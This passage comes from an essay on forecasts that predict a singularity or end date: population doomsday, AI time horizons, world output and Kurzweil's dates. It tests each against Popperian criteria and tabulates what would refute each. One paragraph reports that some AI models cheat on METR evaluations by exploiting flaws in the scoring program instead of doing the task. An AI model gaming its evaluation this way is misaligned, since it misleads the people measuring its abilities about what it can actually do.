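Pedersen's search for the date with the smallest total error always returned the latest date he allowed, because a hyperbola with a distant end date is almost a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the data well. He therefore looked for series that fitted some definite date better than the dates around it. Only the paper count did, and it gave a Tuesday in 2034. Without that series, the method gave no date. Pedersen later corrected three wrong MMLU scores, but the date stayed exactly the same because those scores had no influence on it.

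He concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them was accelerating. His data fit the claim about excitement, but they don't show that machines were improving at a constant rate. Test scores and Copilot's share of code are percentages, so they cannot go to infinity however much machines improve. He also had only two data points for Copilot. He took the logarithm of text per dollar, so a straight line there means exponential growth. The number of papers using a fashionable word could level off as easily as any other fashion, as he acknowledged.

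### Forecasts of slowing

Revenue is one limit on how long present trends can last. The AI Futures Project notes that leading AI companies had annual revenue of about $20 billion in late 2025, growing about fourfold a year. At that pace it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, close to the size of the world economy. Revenue growth therefore has to slow before then, and spending on computers probably has to slow with it. Chip production, electricity and the supply of trained researchers could become limits sooner.

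The effect of slower growth in computing power on the horizon depends on how closely the two are linked. If every doubling of the horizon requires multiplying computing power by the same factor, halving the growth rate of computing power makes each doubling take twice as long. *Timelines Forecast* assumed such a halving from 2029, on the grounds that companies would find it difficult to keep increasing their investment.

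*METR time horizons now 10x year* forecasts an earlier slowdown, in 2026 or 2027, because companies can't keep rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. A company that uses 1 per cent of its computing power for this can increase the amount a hundredfold by moving resources from elsewhere. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the company's total computing power. Ord also expects appreciable slowing from 2027, according to a discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum.

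Feedback from AI to AI research could offset these limits. The AI Futures Project compares how quickly machines get better at choosing experiments with how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does research twice as fast each time its ability doubles. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, it takes three-quarters as long, and the doublings converge on an end date. If each needs three times as much, it takes 1.5 times as long, and the acceleration dies out. Both outcomes occur in the project's simulations because nobody has measured these rates well enough to exclude either.

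*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, warns against expecting a slowdown just because most growth curves eventually flatten. It uses a rule for estimating how long something will last when only its age is known. The median estimate of the time remaining is the time it has lasted so far, and the chance that something that has lasted T years will last another t years is T/(T + t).

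METR's trend began in 2019, so by this rule it has an even chance of continuing until 2033 and a 70 per cent chance of continuing until 2029. But the faster trend since 2024 is only about two years old, so the same rule gives it an even chance of continuing until 2028. The rule is also meant for cases where only the trend's age is known, and the fact that spending cannot grow fourfold a year past 2031 is better evidence of when the trend will end.

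### When the tests run out

The time horizon has become harder to measure as it has grown. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The new set has 31 longer tasks, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks new results, treats values above 16 hours as unreliable.

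AI 2027's exponential and accelerating curves begin to separate at roughly the point where METR can no longer use its tasks to tell which is right. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. For nine months later, an exponential with a doubling time of 4.5 months gives 4 hours, and the accelerating curve gives 4.3. METR measured 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a margin of error wide enough to include both. For August 2026, after eighteen months, the curves give 16 and 29 hours, which METR's tasks can't distinguish.

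Claude Mythos Preview's result in the spring of 2026 was above both curves, which give less than ten hours for that time. But steady doubling every 89 days from the same start gives about 20 hours. The result is therefore good evidence that growth was faster than Lifland and Jurkovic's middle estimate, but it doesn't show that growth was still speeding up.

Cheating makes the problem worse, because some models exploit mistakes in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and estimated its horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted such attempts. The highest figure is more than four doublings above the lowest. If the horizon doubles every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

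The Epoch Capabilities Index is less sensitive to any one set of tasks because it combines results from many tests into a single score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the research institute Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by around 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Epoch's later estimate, with data to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a similar pace. On this index, progress sped up once and then continued at a steady rate, so extrapolating the trend gives no end date.

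The index does not rule out an accelerating horizon, though. A point on the index does not correspond to a fixed number of hours of work, and the AI Futures Project expects the index to rise linearly with the logarithm of computing power and better methods even while the horizon curves upwards. On that view, each extra point would correspond to more doublings of the horizon than the last. Testing this requires reliable horizon measurements for the newest models, which in turn require paying people to complete a large set of tasks that each take weeks.

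## When an end date can be proved wrong

On 14 November 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people. The doomsday forecast was wrong if it was a prediction that the population would be infinite by then, but not if it was a statement of what would happen if growth continued as before, because growth had not. Many of the end dates still to come can be read in these two ways, since the forecasters did not decide in advance what would count as failure.

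### Ruling something out

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. A theory that fits every outcome gives no reason to expect one over another. A forecast meets Popper's requirement if it includes a measurable quantity, a date or range of dates, and an outcome that its author would accept as failure.

The doomsday formula is easy to test before its end date. It gives 10.9 billion people for 2010, and the population estimates behind it typically lay within about 7 per cent of the curve. Von Foerster and his co-authors could have chosen the UN's figure for 2010 as the test and allowed for twice that scatter, so that a figure below 9.4 billion would count as a failure. The UN's figure was 7.0 billion, so the forecast would have failed sixteen years before the predicted doomsday.

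If a forecaster gives an event a 50 per cent chance of happening by 2047, neither outcome refutes the forecast. Popper accepted that this is true of all probability statements and proposed that scientists treat very improbable results as refutations. A forecaster can apply his rule by giving a wide range of dates and accepting that the forecast has failed if the event falls outside it.

### If growth continues as before

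The 1960 paper's subtitle made the infinite population conditional: "if it grows as it has grown". In 1962 the argument in *Science* turned to what people commit themselves to when they make such a statement. In January the journal published a survey of world population growth by Harold Dorn, a demographer who had earlier written about his profession's failed forecasts. On 13 April it published a letter by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, which Umpleby lists under the title "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies".

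Demographers had begun to distinguish projections from forecasts less than twenty years earlier. Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, traces the distinction to the 1940s, when birth rates rose unexpectedly and official figures for future population proved badly wrong. Demand was too strong for statistical agencies to stop publishing such figures, but they feared that the public would start to distrust their censuses too. They began to call the figures projections, which only work out the consequences of stated assumptions. Readers still used them as forecasts, reasonably assuming that an agency would not choose assumptions it thought unrealistic. Keyfitz considers the distinction a useful fiction, since it protected the agencies from blame and still gave people the numbers they needed. By 1982 the UN had largely dropped the fiction and described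 its middle projection as the more likely one.

A conditional forecast can be useful and testable even if its condition is never met. An engineer can calculate the load at which a bridge would collapse without expecting anyone to put that load on it, and a test on a model bridge could show that the calculation is wrong. Hubbert's forecast for American oil was conditional on the total amount of recoverable oil, which geologists could estimate without waiting for production to peak.

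In the doomsday forecast, however, the condition that population grows "as it has grown" means that it follows the fitted hyperbola. When the population leaves the hyperbola, the condition fails and the forecast no longer applies, so only a mistake in the mathematics could make it false. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper had argued that scientists can base predictions on laws but not on trends alone. His example was population growth, which might continue for centuries and then change within a decade.

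Von Foerster and his co-authors could have fixed this by stating what evidence would show that the condition no longer held. The growth rate stopped rising with population in the 1960s, so a careful reader could have set the forecast aside by the mid-1970s.

### Warnings that may have worked

A forecaster can also claim that a disaster did not happen because people heard the warning and acted on it. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". The doomsday paper is a plausible example, since it ended with a call to halve the birth rate, and the birth rate did halve. The press also took the paper as a warning, and Time introduced von Foerster as the latest person to warn of the extinction of the human race.

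Population growth peaked within about three years of the paper, which counts against this explanation. Keyfitz doubts that self-defeating forecasts have any place in the study of population, because nobody understands well enough what makes populations grow or shrink. Warnings may still have an effect, but this ignorance makes it hard for a forecaster to claim credit.

The best evidence for an effect comes from China. Around 1980 the missile scientist Song Jian calculated that the country's population would pass four billion within a century if women kept having three children each. His work helped persuade the government to apply the one-child policy nationwide. But the average number of children per woman had already fallen from nearly six to fewer than three during the 1970s. In Brazil, which had no national programme to reduce births, it fell from about six to fewer than three between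 1960 and the early 1990s.

Warnings may therefore have changed policy in some countries, but birth rates fell widely without them. To make a claim of prevention testable, a forecaster would have to say beforehand who should respond to the warning and how. Researchers could then compare places where people responded with places where they did not.

### From infinity to a change of regime

Johansen and Sornette expect an abrupt and irreversible change of regime in 2052, rather than an infinite population. They compare it with a coin settling on a table. In the ideal equations, the coin moves faster and faster and makes infinitely many turns in a finite time. A real coin speeds up until friction takes over, and then stops suddenly. On this view, the peak in population growth, which they date to 1970, is where something like friction began to matter. The peak came about 80 years before their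 critical time, a gap of only 4 per cent of the two thousand years they studied.

This is a respectable argument in physics, where an infinity often appears where something missing from the equation becomes important. Roodman interprets the infinity in his own model similarly, comparing it to how the older equations of motion work well at ordinary speeds but fail near the speed of light.

But physicists can spin many coins to measure how close to the end friction takes over, while humanity has only one history. The figure of 4 per cent also makes the early departure from the curve look smaller than it is. On a simple hyperbola that ends in 2052, the population doubles between four and five times from the year 1 to 1970, and more than six times in the next 81 years, which make up the last 4 per cent of the period.

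Once a slowdown counts as the start of the transition, the date is hard to refute, because continued acceleration would have supported the curve and slower growth supports the change of regime. Johansen and Sornette do claim that no further innovation of the familiar kind can overcome the transition, so a lasting return to population growth above 2.1 per cent a year would count against them. But demographers can explain the slowdown by falling birth rates, without any critical time. To test their own explanation against the demographic one, Johansen and Sornette would have to say what the new regime will be like and how to recognise it.

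### Events that nobody could recognise

Vague descriptions cause similar trouble. IEEE Spectrum gives an example from Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which forecasts that drugs that block blood vessel growth will help reduce cancer. In a playful dialogue in the same book, a woman from the future tells Kurzweil that these and other treatments have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer. He replies that he had not been willing to predict that. He could have cited the first passage if the drugs worked moderately well and the second if they worked very well.

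A forecast can also be safe because it has already come true somewhere. In 1987 the French were using almost three million terminals to look up telephone numbers and talk to strangers, and the same system sold train tickets. Admirers nonetheless credit Kurzweil with foreseeing in 1990 that people would use networked computers for everyday tasks.

Forecasters have a reason to avoid exact descriptions. Nobody in 1990 could have specified a smartphone, and a forecast that named the wrong device would be judged wrong over a detail. Kurzweil fairly asks reviewers not to read his words too narrowly, but he often relies on their literal meaning when defending himself.

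Written rules are a better way to judge a forecast than generous readings. For their bet on the year 2029, Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor agreed that three judges would each interview a computer and three people for two hours each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer must do at least as well as two of the people. The result will decide the bet, though not whether such a machine thinks as people do. Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 has no such rules, and he has described the event in two different ways.

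### Dates that move

Revising a date is not an evasion in itself, since a forecaster who ignored new data would be doing a worse job. The earlier dates must stay on the record, though, so that each of them can fail. The speed at which a date moves is also evidence about the curve. On a hyperbola, the growth rate g is k divided by the time left, which gives

t_c = t + k/g.

Anyone can calculate the end date from a single year's growth. If the quantity follows the hyperbola, the date stays the same every year. If growth is steady, the time remaining, k/g, is constant, so the date moves one year later each year. If the growth rate is falling, the date moves later by more than a year each year.

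The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner repeated the doomsday calculation with the 1972 population, which he put at 3.73 billion. He took the growth rate as 5.0 × 10⁻¹² a year for each person alive, or about 1.9 per cent in total. With k equal to 1, the end was 54 years away, again in 2026. The date had not moved in twelve years because the formula's growth rate, which was rising, and the actual rate, which was falling, happened to be nearly equal in the early 1970s, so the agreement was weaker support for the curve than it looked. In 2025 the population grew by 69 million, or 0.84 per cent, and the same calculation gives an end date of about 2144, some 118 years later than the date it gave 53 years earlier.

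The same test applies to the refits by Johansen and Sornette and by Roodman. Each added year of data moved their end dates later by most of a year. That is closer to what steady growth would produce than to hyperbolic growth, under which the date would stay fixed.

### Tests before the due date

Keyfitz points out that nobody can check a typical population forecast for 20 or 30 years. By the time demographers find out how good their early work was, it is too late to encourage them or to tell them to stop. People who forecast unemployment find out within months, which Keyfitz thinks makes them more careful.

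A simple hyperbola can be checked much earlier, because the quantity has to double whenever the remaining time halves. Starting from 1960, the time left before doomsday halved by 1993, again by 2010 and again by 2018, so the population should have been about 5.5, 11 and 22 billion in those years. The actual population matched the first figure but was four billion below the second.

Passing the first check meant little, because steady exponential growth would have passed it too. A check is informative only where a rival curve predicts a clearly different result. The forecaster should fit both curves to the same early data and record both predictions before looking at what followed. Sealing the predictions, as Sornette's group did for financial bubbles, prevents anyone from changing them later, but the forecaster still needs a rival curve to compare against.

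Backtests apply this comparison to the past, and repeating them for many starting years makes a poor method less likely to look good by luck. Roodman's 14 backtests were useful for this reason. Backtests are still weaker tests than real forecasts, because a researcher who chooses an equation today already knows roughly how the data turned out.

Forecasts that come with probabilities can be scored. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The AI Futures Project first gave a superhuman coder about a 55 per cent chance of existing by the end of 2027, and later 30 per cent. If nobody builds one by then, the first forecast will score 0.30 and the second 0.09, and if somebody does, they will score 0.20 and 0.49.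 A forecaster who moves a probability closer to the outcome gets a better score for the new forecast, but the earlier one still counts. One event is weak evidence of skill, so forecasters need many such questions with early deadlines.

### World output on the way to 2047

Roodman gives two points on the smooth curve that ends in 2047. GWP is $500 trillion in 2037, ten years before the end, and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, one year before it. Output therefore grows about 61-fold when the time left shrinks to a tenth. The logarithm of 61 to base ten is about 1.79, which is the exponent:

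GWP = $30.7 quadrillion/(2047 − t)^1.79.

The table compares this curve with growth of 3 per cent a year since 2019, roughly the actual pace so far. Both are in trillions of 1990 dollars.

| Year | Curve ending in 2047 | Growth on the curve over the previous year | 3 per cent a year since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 133 | 8.7% | 91 |
| 2027 | 145 | 9.1% | 93 |
| 2028 | 159 | 9.6% | 96 |
| 2029 | 175 | 10.1% | 99 |
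| 2030 | 194 | 10.8% | 102 |

World output has grown by less than 8 per cent in every year since 1950. Even in 2021, when economies recovered from the pandemic, it grew by a little over 6 per cent. To return to the curve by 2030, it would have to grow by 21 per cent a year from 2026.

Forecasts based on ordinary exponential growth have been much more accurate. A 2019 forecast that extended the previous two decades' average growth of 3.7 per cent would have given about $95 trillion for 2026, which is 5 per cent too high, while the hyperbola's figure is almost 50 per cent too high.

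A more lenient test restarts the curve from actual output in 2026, with the same constants. This moves the end date to 2052, but output still has to start growing by about 7 per cent a year immediately. Roodman's range for the median date extends to 2063, and even a curve with that end date and the same exponent requires growth of nearly 5 per cent in 2026.

The smooth path to 2047 has therefore already failed. Roodman's full model, which includes random shocks, has not been ruled out, because it gives only probabilities. It would be reasonable to reject the whole range of end dates if growth averages less than 5 per cent a year from 2027 to 2031, since even the curve ending in 2063 requires faster growth by then. An explosion could still happen near 2047 if growth jumped in the 2030s, but that would need a cause not reflected in the past figures.

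### Dates still open

Two of the remaining dates can also be checked before they arrive. Kurzweil's calculation for 2045 requires the computing power that $1,000 buys to grow more than a hundredfold between 2032 and 2035. At the pace he reported for the years since 2005, it would grow about fivefold. Johansen and Sornette's stock-price curve, which ends in 2053, has already failed one check, because the Dow Jones never closed above 31,000 from 2018 to 2020, well short of the level they predicted.

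In the table, the earliest informative year is the first year in which the forecast differs clearly from a continuation of ordinary trends.

| Date | Claim | What would refute it | Earliest informative year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | No computer passes under the rules of the bet by the end of the year | 2029, or sooner if a computer passes |
| 2030 | Yakovenko: world population peaks | Population still growing in 2031, or after 2050 with the delay he allows | 2025, when the increase was 69 million instead of about 40 million |
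| 2030 | Vinge: superhuman intelligence exists by this year | Its absence, but he set no test for recognising it | None until people agree on a test |
| 2045 | Kurzweil: the Singularity | On his 2005 definition, a year's new computers have less than a billion times the capacity of all human brains | About 2035 |
| 2047 | Roodman: median date of an economic explosion | World growth averages below 5 per cent a year from 2027 to 2031 | 2022, when growth was about half the 7 per cent required |
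| 2052, give or take ten years | Johansen and Sornette: a change of regime | A lasting return to population growth above 2.1 per cent a year; otherwise unclear | 2018 to 2020 for the stock-price curve; none for the change of regime until someone defines it |
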